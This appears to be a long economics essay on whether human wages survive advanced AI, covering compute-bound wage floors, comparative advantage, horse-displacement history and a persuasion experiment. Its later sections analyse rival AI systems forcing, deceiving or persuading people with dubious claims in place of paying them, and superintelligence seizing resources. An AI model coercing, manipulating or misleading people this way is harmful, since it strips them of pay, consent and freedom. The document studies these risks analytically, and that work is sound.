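Labour's share of total income goes to zero whatever happens to wages, because output grows with compute and the value of labour does not. This may take a long time. Restrepo, using a 2023 estimate, puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second. If eight billion people each count for 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they amount to 8,000 times that capacity, and compute would have to double about 13 times to match them. If each person counts for 10¹⁸, it would take about 23 doublings.

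### Objections to the model

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, replied to Restrepo in *Discussion*. They doubt that compute could replace an athlete, since the human struggle is much of what spectators pay to see. They do not think this weakens the theory much, because output could still grow without limit if AI could do enough kinds of work, even if it could not do a few. But it matters a lot to people in those few occupations, because their pay has a ceiling only if something can substitute for them.

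Thompson and colleagues' more serious objection is to constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling every input doubles output. Rare earth minerals might limit growth however much compute there is. Restrepo's production function also combines what the economy can make with what people want, and wants change as people become richer. Thompson and colleagues point to evidence that richer consumers spend more of their income on health care, education and entertainment. If such demand kept raising the price of a service that only people could provide, the service would be a bottleneck under Restrepo's own definition, and compute could never replace the people providing it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether any work that people value highly has an infinite compute requirement.

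They are also less confident that workers will benefit. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job, so moving from today's partial automation to full automation could hurt workers even if both leave them better off than no automation. The wage floor also exists only because employers compete. A few very rich owners of AI might stop competing and become powerful enough to pay people less than their work adds to output. The floor would then fail even though the compute it stands for was still valuable.

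The last criticism is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues show that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Graphics chips, which do most AI computing, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If progress slows, replacing people could remain possible but unprofitable for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis which found that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of the technology halved every year.

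Better algorithms would have the opposite effect. By one estimate they report, improvements in algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were worth a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models. That figure is about training AI systems rather than running them. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. If algorithms kept improving instead, the wage floor would keep falling.

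### Hanson and Bostrom

Economists have worried about machines that replace labour at least since David Ricardo wrote about them in 1821. Robin Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models this replacement as part of economic growth. In the model, computers are at first too expensive to do most jobs, but they make human workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. As computers get cheaper, building machines that can take a worker's place eventually becomes profitable. Investors then keep building them until a machine earns only enough to cover its cost, including the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. A person doing the same work can earn no more than the machine, so wages fall along with the price of computers.

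In Hanson's numerical example, computer prices halve every two years. The economy doubles every 16 years before machines replace people and every 18 months afterwards. After ten years of these price falls, a wage of $20 an hour would drop to about 60 cents.

Hanson's forecast is bleaker than Restrepo's, in which the wage stops falling once it reaches the value of the compute that the worker saves. In Restrepo's model, the output from one more unit of compute settles at *A* as compute grows, because compute can do every kind of work and nothing else is scarce. Hanson assumes that returns diminish even when all inputs grow together, as they would if something like land stayed fixed, so each additional machine or worker adds less. Whether people keep a decent wage after they become replaceable may depend more on land and energy than on AI.

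Hanson also allowed that wages could rise with the economy again if customers wanted certain services from a real person, perhaps for the status, and spent a constant share of their money on them. He considered a version in which people's advantage over machines varies from job to job. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, but if it has no limit and grows quickly enough, wages could keep rising. Machines could go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years if output per person grew by 22 per cent a year and people's advantage differed threefold between a job a quarter of the way up the scale and one three quarters of the way up.

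Bostrom applied similar reasoning to a world with many AI systems in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 17*, his prediction about wages assumes cheap substitutes that spread rapidly, light regulation and secure property rights. Capital, including the AI systems, would then earn all the income, and people with no capital would depend on charity or redistribution.

Bostrom also expects the number of AI systems to grow until resources run short, if each new one can draw on a common pool. Many of these systems could employ humans, but they would also compete with humans for jobs. If a new system will do a job for little more than its running costs, a human applicant gains little from having thousands of AI systems to bargain with.

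### Rival buyers and rival sellers

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models how AI affects different groups of workers. In the model, people whom AI can replace earn less as AI becomes more productive, because their pay follows AI's price. The wages of people who help to build AI grow faster than the economy. The wages of doctors, teachers and others who use AI but do not compete with it grow at the same rate as the economy.

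Jackson and Kanik then compare competing AI producers with a monopolist. A monopolist charges more for AI and sells less of it, so it displaces fewer workers and the wages of replaceable people fall less, although the economy as a whole produces less. Rivalry between AI systems can therefore hurt people as well as help them. If the two systems bidding for an electrician also compete to sell repair robots, they will lower the price of those robots and, with it, the most she can earn. She would do best if many employers competed to hire her and only one maker sold the robots.

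Her pay also depends on whether other electricians are out of work. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind model companies that combine people with rented copies of an AI system. A company that uses both will offer a worker as much as it saves on AI rent by employing her. But if any workers in a group are idle, the whole group earns only its reservation wage, much like the four crews competing for three repairs.

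In their numerical example, 14 people with a reservation wage of 0.25 work as coders, writers or coordinators, and a copy of the AI system rents for 1. Without AI, the coders and writers earn 4.15 each. When an AI system about as capable as the average person appears, they all keep their jobs but their pay falls to 2.90. When AI is better than everyone at coding and writing, but not at coordinating, their pay falls to 0.39, while coordinators, who are the weakest at coding and writing, earn 0.48. The coders and writers are still employed and earn slightly more than their reservation wage, but they have lost more than nine tenths of their original pay.

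Imas and colleagues also raise the reservation wage to 1 to see how people lose their jobs. In one case, AI gets better at coding and writing inside companies that employ both people and machines. These companies let go of their human specialists a few at a time. Some specialists were already idle, so pay stays at the reservation wage throughout and there is no premium left to lose. In the other case, AI gets better at coordinating. All twelve specialists keep their jobs, in companies staffed only by people, until all-AI companies become cheaper. Then all twelve lose their jobs at once, along with any premium they still had.

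Imas and colleagues find that a small employer can keep wages up for a whole group, much as a losing bidder keeps up the price in an auction. Its closure may therefore hurt wages far more than its share of output would suggest. In one simulation, large AI companies drive out a few small human ones, and wages drop to the reservation level. Imas and colleagues stress that these are model results, not forecasts.

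Average pay can also be a misleading guide to how people as a group are doing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats a job as a bundle of core tasks, and a person keeps the job as long as there is at least one task AI cannot do. If every job has five such tasks and AI can do 90 per cent of all tasks, people still hold about 41 per cent of jobs. When AI can do 99 per cent, they hold about 5 per cent. The paper finds that total labour income can fall towards zero while average pay in the remaining jobs stays steady or even rises, if AI makes those workers productive enough. A wage survey that left out people without work could therefore show no decline.

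## The view that people stay worth paying

Under Restrepo's wage floor, people can still sell their work even after AI has learned to do it. Some economists are much more optimistic and think people could be well paid even if AI became better than them at every task. They could be right if compute always has more valuable uses than the work people do, if some tasks resist automation, or if buyers want a person to provide certain things.

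### Compute has better uses

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, starts from the fact that the world has only so much compute at any moment. Using it for one job means giving up another, and the value of the job given up is the opportunity cost. By the principle of comparative advantage, an AI system may therefore gain by leaving people some work that it could do better itself.

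Suppose that in an hour one unit of compute can produce 100 circuit designs or inspect 10 power lines, while a person can produce one design or inspect one line. The AI system is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 designs for each line it inspects, and the person gives up only one. If the person does the inspecting, any price between one and 10 designs per line leaves both better off.

A system with 10 units of compute that needs 20 inspections could do them itself with two units and make 800 designs with the other eight. If it instead hired 20 people for an hour at five designs each, it could make 1,000 designs and keep 900 after paying them. Each person would earn five designs instead of the one they could have made alone. A single system might pay little more than one design per inspection, but two systems competing for too few inspectors would push the price towards 10 designs.

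In Smith's own example, an AI is a better doctor than a human, providing $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment where the human provides $200. The same compute could provide $2,000 of value doing electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the human doctor can earn elsewhere, which is probably much less than the $1,200 needed to match.

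The usual objection is that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that abundant AI would make society richer, and that a richer society would spend more on the most valuable things AI can do, so the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else would keep rising. If average income reached $10 million a year, he suggests, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. This reply holds only if valuable new uses for compute keep appearing. If a system ran out of circuit designs worth making, it would no longer give up 10 of them to avoid an inspection.

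Smith also takes the number of AI workers as fixed at any given time. An Econlib article compares AI to a master weaver in 1800s Lancashire who works twice as fast as his apprentice but leaves him to wind the bobbins, because the master's time is better spent at the loom. The weaver could not copy himself. One reader of Maxwell Tabarrok's *What about the horses* (2025), an essay that defends human wages, pointed out that raising a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI system takes about 20 minutes. Copies still need chips to run on, so the objection is weaker when chips are scarce.

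### Trading with ants

People who doubt that AI systems would pay us often point to ants, which we don't trade with. *We don’t trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that the main obstacle to that trade is communication. Ants could do many things we would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes, finding leaks or chasing other insects away from crops. We can't get most of this by force, and we can't buy it because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give them in return. They might also lack the concepts or memory to keep a bargain.

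Grace estimates what an ant colony would charge. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, which would cost around $3 as sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants would need a reason to give up foraging. She thinks they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for that money. Meat ants take perhaps three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, or about 70 grams a day, and she guesses that the cafeteria's daily crumbs weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. These are rough guesses, but the ants would still be worth hiring if she were wrong by a factor of several.

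AI systems can talk to us, so the obstacle that prevents trade with ants would not apply. But Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, while AI systems will probably do everything people do at some point. We may then become less useful to AI systems than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. She adds that even an unskilled creature can offer to move out of the way. A household might put a plate of honey in the garden if that would persuade the ants to leave the kitchen. The household would be paying for consent rather than labour, and would pay no more than it would cost to remove the ants.

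### A gain from trade may not be a living

Comparative advantage implies only that both sides gain at some price. *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026) points out that this is compatible with very low wages, few jobs and almost all of the gains going to the owners of capital.

Some of the gain may also disappear in practice. Steve Newman's *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that people would often waste whatever they were working with. Nobody will have a person drive a delivery van if AI drives more safely. In the example above, if one human inspection in 100 caused damage worth 1,000 designs, the expected damage from each inspection would be 10 designs, the entire gain. Newman adds that an AI system might finish a job in less time than it would need to explain it to a person. If instructing and checking an inspector used as much compute as four designs, the most the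 system would pay for an inspection would drop from 10 designs to six.

A larger difficulty is that people need food, heating and other goods, which take energy to supply. Suppose that energy is the only limit on compute, and that supplying a person for an hour takes a twentieth of the energy that one unit of compute uses. An AI system could make five designs with that energy. Now suppose that AI becomes equally more efficient at designing and inspecting, so that an inspection still takes as much compute as 10 designs.

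| Energy efficiency of AI | Most a system would pay for an inspection | Designs it could make with the energy that keeps the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 10 | 5 |
| Twice as high | 10 | 10 |
| Ten times as high | 10 | 50 |

The inspector has the same comparative advantage in every row, but in the last row her pay does not cover her upkeep. More bidders would not raise her pay enough, because no system will pay 50 designs for work worth 10.

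This is roughly what happened to horses. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives a simplified case in which a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs and the horse gives up only five, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If a farmer has three acres to plough and the horse does one of them, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling that freight earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

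England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark's observation that there was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed. By 1960 the horse population of the United States had fallen 85 per cent from its peak.

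Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, calculated how much land the animals used. A mature farm horse needed the crop from about three acres a year. American horses and mules consumed the output of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, but only 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people. In about 1910, farm horses and mules also fed on around 80 million acres of pasture, most of which later went to dairy cows and beef cattle. By 1944 the tractor was also saving 760 million hours a year of labour spent looking after the animals.

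Cheaper feed did not stop the decline of the horse, although the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Smith thinks feed was never the main problem, and that horses lost out because land for city stables and their keepers' time became more valuable in other uses. Olmstead and Rhode treat the price of feed as partly a result of the tractor's spread. Each horse that left a farm reduced the demand for hay, which made the remaining horses cheaper to keep and slowed their decline. Something similar could happen to people if AI made food and housing prices fall faster than wages.

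The comparison with horses has limits. Tabarrok argues that engines were better than horses at all their tasks by about the same factor, which left horses with no speciality, and that horses could not learn to drive tractors. Readers of his essay replied that horses did have advantages, since they reproduce, repair themselves and find their own food, but that these mattered little because factories could make engines so quickly. People are certainly more adaptable than horses, but this would help them less against a machine that could also learn each new job, probably sooner than they could.

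### Sunlight and the option of being left alone

In the standard theory of trade, each side can refuse to trade and live on what it produces. A country that stops trading still has its fields and workshops, so trade can't leave it worse off than isolation. A person whose former fields are covered with solar panels doesn't have that option and may have to accept whatever an AI system offers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, makes this objection in *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. The essay answers people who think AI systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Seen from the Sun, Earth takes up less than half a billionth of the sky, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only that fraction of its energy by leaving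 a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that does not mean he will, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise would not leave the gap just because it would lose so little.

Yudkowsky then considers whether people could buy the sunlight. He compares this with trying to get $77 from Arnault for an Oreo. Even if Arnault valued the Oreo at more than $77, he would not pay that much when he could buy one elsewhere for less. Yudkowsky accepts that two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, and illustrates this with hot dogs and buns. But he argues that the example assumes both countries go on existing, and that it does not show people could use $77 of sunlight to make something a superintelligence would value more than what it could make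 with that sunlight itself. He adds that Europeans could gain from trading with Native Americans and still gain more by taking their land, and that they did both.

Several readers thought the essay proved less than its title claims. Matthew Barnett, an economics researcher, pointed out that workers regularly earn more than $77 from billionaires, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that people would have nothing of comparable value to sell to AI systems. The essay shows only that an AI system's wealth is no reason for it to pay. It does not settle how much human work would be worth or what it would cost to replace.

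Other readers objected that a superintelligence might care about people a little, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued, and that a little might be enough when sparing them would take so little. One noted that Arnault has given eight-figure sums to charity. Another put the total at around $100 million, or about a cent for each person on Earth, and a third replied that an AI system willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival would not necessarily give up the chance to mine the planet under their feet. Yudkowsky answered that he was attacking only the argument from the size of the solar system. If an AI system did care about people, he said, the size would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going, which is a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

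Yudkowsky's argument also depends on at least one AI system wanting all the energy it can get. He expects companies to keep building persistent, ambitious systems because those are the ones that solve hard problems and earn money. Having several rivals makes it more likely that at least one is this ambitious, and that one alone could use up the sunlight the others would have spared.

### Tasks that resist automation

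People might also stay valuable because AI cannot do some essential part of the work. Suppose a building project has 10 steps, each taking one person one day, and a finished project is worth $1,000. A hundred people can complete 10 projects a day and earn $100 each. If AI then does nine steps at almost no cost, all 100 people can move to the tenth step and complete 100 projects a day. If projects are still worth $1,000 each, everyone's pay can rise to nearly $1,000 a day.

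If instead only 10 people know how to do the tenth step, they still complete 10 projects a day, but the other 90 have nothing to do. AI systems competing for the 10 workers' help could bid their pay up to nearly $1,000. Once AI learned the tenth step, those workers would lose their scarcity premium, as the repair workers did.

Horses went through a similar rise and fall. *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts how railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade in England. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But the trains brought far more passengers and goods to the stations, and horses were needed to carry them the last few miles. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Motor vehicles then took over the last few miles too.

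Early tractors on American farms could plough but could not work among growing crops. A model introduced in 1924 could do both, and such general-purpose machines made up 38 per cent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 per cent in 1940. Even so, most farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor. In 1920, farm horses could do work that no machine on sale could do, which protected them well from replacement for a few years but very little over a few decades.

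In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that automation will probably raise wages until it reaches some threshold, after which they will collapse. He also says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He thinks it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck.

How far pay would fall depends on how closely AI can substitute for people. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can replace people in every task. According to Tabarrok, Barnett's model treats AI workers as perfect substitutes for human ones, so a billion new AI workers have the same effect as a billion new people. If the number of machines and buildings grows more slowly, each worker adds less and earns less. Tabarrok objects that perfect substitutes must replace each other at the same rate in every job, so an AI system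 that can replace 10 programmers would also have to replace exactly 10 mechanics and 10 piano teachers. Economists have found that even workers with and without degrees are not perfect substitutes for each other, so he thinks people and AI are unlikely to be.

The International Center for Law & Economics, in *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory*, agrees that the pessimistic argument depends almost entirely on AI being a "perfect substitute" for human labour. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, makes a related point about labour's share of income. It could fall from 60 to 30 per cent in many ways, but it can reach zero only under special conditions, such as perfect substitution.

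Imperfect substitution is a weaker defence than this suggests. The AI system in the inspection example was also an imperfect substitute, since one unit of compute could replace 100 people at design but only 10 at inspection. That difference set the maximum an inspector could earn, but did not ensure that the maximum was enough to live on. Tabarrok acknowledges the related problem that people may produce more with AI's help and still earn less, if AI makes what they produce so plentiful that prices fall by more than output rises.

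Another reason for Tabarrok's optimism is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. When machines make some things very cheap, people spend the savings on things that machines have not made cheaper. Google made research much faster, but people spent little of the gain on Google and more of it on restaurants and health care. This effect would keep wages high in the least automated jobs as long as such jobs exist and people have the money to pay for them. Tabarrok's worst case is that AI stops getting smarter while robots improve quickly. Robots could then take over many human jobs without making society rich enough to create demand for others.

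### Things people want from people

Most of the jobs that horses still have, such as racing and giving rides, require a horse. People may likewise keep some jobs that require a person, as Hanson allowed. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, lists the "relational sector" as one candidate for what will stay scarce. In this sector, part of what customers pay for is the involvement of another person. Tabarrok also expects a market in handmade luxury goods, partly because people compete for status. A handmade bowl confers status because few people can have one, so cheap machine-made bowls would not satisfy the demand.

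This argument holds even if AI is better than people at everything, because the buyer cares about who did the work. But the buyer has to be able to tell whether a person did it. One of Tabarrok's readers imagines robots that look and feel exactly like people and do every job better. Customers might still prefer a real person, but they would need proof, and somebody would have to stop robots from passing as human. Tabarrok worries that people might spend most of their lives in virtual worlds, where AI systems would make the things that confer status.

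The buyers in this argument are mostly people, which limits what we can learn from it about rival AI systems. Suppose 10 people own shares in AI companies and receive $10,000 in total, 90 others own nothing, and everybody spends 30 per cent of their income on human services and the rest on things AI makes. Counting what the 90 spend on one another's services, total spending on human services comes to about $4,290, or $48 for each of the 90. If the AI systems owned themselves and paid nothing to shareholders, the $10,000 would disappear, and spending on human services would fall to nothing as people spent their remaining money on AI goods. People could still make things for one another, but they would need land and energy.

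In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, while living standards rise because people also have income from investments and other sources. They might live well on that other income without any demand for their work. AI systems would pay extra for human involvement only if they valued it for its own sake or needed something only a person can give, such as a town's legally binding consent.

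### How scarce compute stays and what people use up

Much of the disagreement is about how scarce compute will remain. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of research from Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million AI agents at once on the most advanced models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, so these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people on a 40-hour week. If an hour of an agent's time were worth about as much as an hour of a person's, AI systems would still have good reason to leave a great deal of work to people. But Epoch AI also estimates that the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, which would make the case for leaving work to people much weaker.

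Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, AI work that costs $20 an hour today would cost about $1.50 in a year and 12 cents in two. Smith could reply that the price of last year's performance is a poor guide to what compute is worth in its best new use. The Econlib article also gives a reason to doubt that the fall can continue. It reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, and calculates that chips could become only about 140 times denser before their smallest parts were a single atom wide. But better algorithms can also make AI cheaper.

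The other half of the disagreement is about whether people and AI systems need the same things. Smith thinks the difficulty of making chips is the main limit on compute. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. As long as chips are the limit, an AI system cannot turn a person's food or electricity into more computing, so it gives up very little by keeping people alive. If chips became plentiful and energy or land became the limit, every acre and kilowatt-hour that people used would mean less compute. People's work would then have to be worth more than what those resources could produce in a data centre, just as horses' work had to be worth more than the beef and milk their pasture could produce.

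Smith accepts that this could leave people unable to afford food. When he republished his essay in 2026, he described it as an argument for some limit on data centres' use of energy and land. Newman objects that this differs from Smith's original argument, since people would then depend on a political decision to keep resources for them.

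## The view that rivals would take, persuade or ally instead of paying

Smith, Tabarrok and Restrepo disagree about how much human work will be worth, but they all assume that an AI system that needs it will pay for it. The system might instead force or trick the electrician into making the repair, or persuade a town to give its permit away. If any of these takes few resources, people could be irreplaceable and still earn almost nothing. Their gain from rivalry between AI systems could then end long before machines could do their work.

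### When taking is cheaper than paying

The cost of taking is what a buyer would spend to get an input by force or deceit, including any punishment it expects and any loss from work that an unwilling person does badly. It limits a bid in the same way as the cost of a robot:

*most a buyer will offer = the smallest of the input's value, its replacement cost and the cost of taking it*

In the first version of the bidding example, the repair was worth 100 to A and 80 to B, and the electrician earned 80. Now suppose either system could force her to do the job at a cost of 25. Neither would offer more than 25, so she would earn 25, even if no repair robot existed. Without B, A would still pay her reservation price of 10, so the competition premium falls from 70 to 15.

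Force is worse for her than a cheap robot. If a robot costs 5, she stays at home, whereas if forcing her costs 5, she does the repair unpaid. A robot also ends the contest, because the losing bidder can use one and leave her alone. But if B can seize her for 25, it can still gain 55 by taking her after A hires her and before she starts, so A has to protect her or risk losing her.

Rivalry can therefore raise the cost of taking. A's guards raise B's cost of seizing the electrician, but they don't stop A from forcing her. She needs B to offer her shelter from A. If each system shelters people who flee the other, and this raises the cost of force to 90 for both, A will offer up to 90 and B up to 80, so her pay returns to 80.

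Rivalry can also lower the cost of taking. Suppose that only 5 of the original 25 is the cost of the force itself, and the other 20 is what a system expects to lose later, when workers avoid it or a government retaliates. Two systems racing for a decisive lead may care little about later losses, like the impatient systems in Thompson's model. If they count the 20 as only 4, force costs them 9, which is less than the electrician's reservation price, so they will use it.

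| Situation | Cost of force to each system | What the electrician earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither system can use force | none possible | 80 |
| Either system can force her | 25 | 25 |
| Each shelters people who flee from the other | 90 | 80 |
| Both are racing and care little about later losses | 9 | nothing |

Force will work better on some inputs than on others. A system that seizes a warehouse of chips can use them immediately, but a captured electrician can work slowly, leave a fault in place or run away, so her captor has to keep watching her. Economists have studied this problem mainly through serfdom and slavery.

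### Why scarce labour can invite force

The economist Evsey Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, argued that a scarcity of workers, which usually strengthens their position, can also lead to them losing their freedom. Suppose land is free and a peasant can grow 100 sacks of grain on his own farm, of which he needs 40 to live. To hire him, a landowner has to offer about 100, which leaves the landowner with nothing. If the law ties the peasant to the estate, the landowner can take up to 60. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can.

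His main case is Russia. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden in 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595. Taxes could not pay for its armies, so it gave land to the men who served in them and expected peasants to support them. The peasants were free, and many moved to better soil after Moscow began to conquer the Volga region in 1552. Landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed. The great magnates did best because they could offer privileges and protection, and they wanted peasants to remain free to move. The smaller landholders, who were repeatedly outbid, wanted the state to stop peasants from moving. When leaders of the gentry negotiated in 1610 and 1611 to put a Polish prince on the Russian throne, they demanded that peasants be barred from moving. Russia's peasants had been free before 1550, but a century later they were serfs.

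In the auction, B's losing bid raised the electrician's pay. Domar's account suggests that bidders who keep losing will try to end the auction. Ivan the Terrible and then the civil wars that began in 1598 also weakened the magnates who had protected the peasants, leaving the peasants without allies.

Domar admits that England after the Black Death does not fit his theory. The plague killed so many people after 1348 that land became plentiful, but serfdom did not return. He suspects that the landowners could not unite, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract new ones, while those who had lost few wanted to keep theirs from leaving. Scarcity gives buyers a motive to use force, but they also need a government that will help them or enough unity to act without it.

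Domar also expects forced labour to become pointless when people are plentiful, because a free worker then costs little more than a slave's upkeep. Slaves "become free provided they stay poor". Cheap machines could have the same effect. If a repair robot cost 5, no system would spend 25 on forcing the electrician to work, so she would be safe from force but unemployed. The motive to use force is therefore strongest while AI systems still need people, which is also when competition between them is supposed to make people better off.

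### What decides how much force employers use

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which scarcity can either protect workers or endanger them. An employer meets a worker who has no savings. It spends money on "guns", which stand for any means of making refusal painful, and offers her a contract. She accepts if

*expected pay − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ outside option − guns*

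The worker's outside option is what she could get elsewhere. Her work either succeeds or fails, and harder work makes success more likely. The employer pays her only when she succeeds, and each extra unit of guns lets the employer cut that payment by one unit.

Threats therefore save the employer more when the worker succeeds more often. If she succeeds half the time, one more unit of guns saves half a unit of pay on average. If she succeeds 80 per cent of the time, it saves 0.8. If the tenth unit of guns costs 0.5 and the sixteenth costs 0.8, the employer will stop at 10 units in the first case and at 16 in the second.

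Employers in this model use more force on people whose work is more valuable, because they want more effort from them. A worker is therefore better off with a less productive employer, whereas the electrician in the auction gained when the repair was worth more to the bidders. Employers use less force on workers with a good outside option. Hard work from these workers is more expensive, so the employer settles for less of it and gains less from threats.

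A shortage of workers raises both the value of their work and what they could earn elsewhere. Employers use more force when the gap between the two grows and less when it shrinks. Suppose an electrician's work is worth 100 to an employer and she could earn 10 elsewhere, a gap of 90. If a shortage raises these to 130 and 20, the gap grows to 110. If it raises them to 130 and 60, the gap shrinks to 70. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this could explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death but grew in the east. Western peasants could move to towns. In the east, towns were few and weak, and strong western demand kept the price of farm goods high.

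Scarcity can also make force a bad investment, because an employer that has to buy guns before finding a worker to coerce might never find one. If its chance of finding a worker halves, the guns cost twice as much per worker it can expect to coerce. For the same reason, an AI system might decide that a fleet of guard drones is not worth building to control a handful of electricians.

Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, used this model to study 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. They found that lords used more coercion where labour was scarcer relative to land. The effect weakened as labour became scarcer still, and it was much stronger when they counted animal as well as human labour. Studying a single society let them hold political conditions roughly constant. But the villagers were already serfs, so the result does not show how often free workers lose their freedom when they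 become scarce.

In their model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that employers do not compete to attract workers, which they consider realistic because serfs could not leave and slaves were usually captives. Rival employers matter only because workers can escape to them, and some of them also use force. Suppose that free work elsewhere is worth 60 to a worker and that the typical threat of force would cost her 10. If half the employers she might reach use force, her outside option is worth 50, because she may have to escape more than once. If four fifths of them do, it is worth 20. A second AI system is little help to a captive electrician if it would also force her to work.

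Buyers can compete hard for people without those people gaining anything. Domar notes that in a well-organised slave market, a slave's price is close to the present value of everything he will produce beyond his upkeep, and the seller receives that money. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that trading slaves makes them worse off, because it moves them to the most productive employers, who use the most force.

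It is uncertain how well this would carry over to AI systems. Forced labour still exists. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an International Labour Organization estimate of more than 12.3 million forced labourers worldwide, and note that many employers lure people with promises of good conditions and then refuse to let them leave. But forced labour is rarer in work that needs care and skill. In the model, workers who expect force avoid learning anything that would make them more useful to their employer, and they may have reason to sabotage its equipment. Repairing a substation is skilled work, and a resentful electrician could do a lot of damage. However, how easily employers can use force in the model depends on technology as well as law, and AI systems could be much better than any overseer at watching people.

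### Persuasion as a substitute for payment

Force is a poor way to get consent, because a town that signs a permit under threat may be able to cancel it later. Persuasion leaves the permit valid. People charge for consent because they would rather not give it, so if an AI system convinces them that a data centre will benefit them, they may ask for less or for nothing.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems persuade, using four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British volunteers rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then exchanged text messages with either a human or one of several AI models, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI.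 The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating relative to people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Average shift towards the policy | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
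| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the humans good reasons to try. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, the debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best persuaders in both groups won up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The shift they produced rose to 9.7 points, but the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

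The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages of about human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so an AI system seeking consent might win it by making many dubious claims.

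Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Suppose 800 of a town's 1,000 voters oppose a data centre and the rest support it. If an AI system talked to all 800 opponents and won over 48 per cent of them, 584 voters would be in favour. Human persuaders would bring the total to between 392 and 472, short of a majority. The AI's conversations would take about 187 hours in total, but it could hold them all on the same evening.

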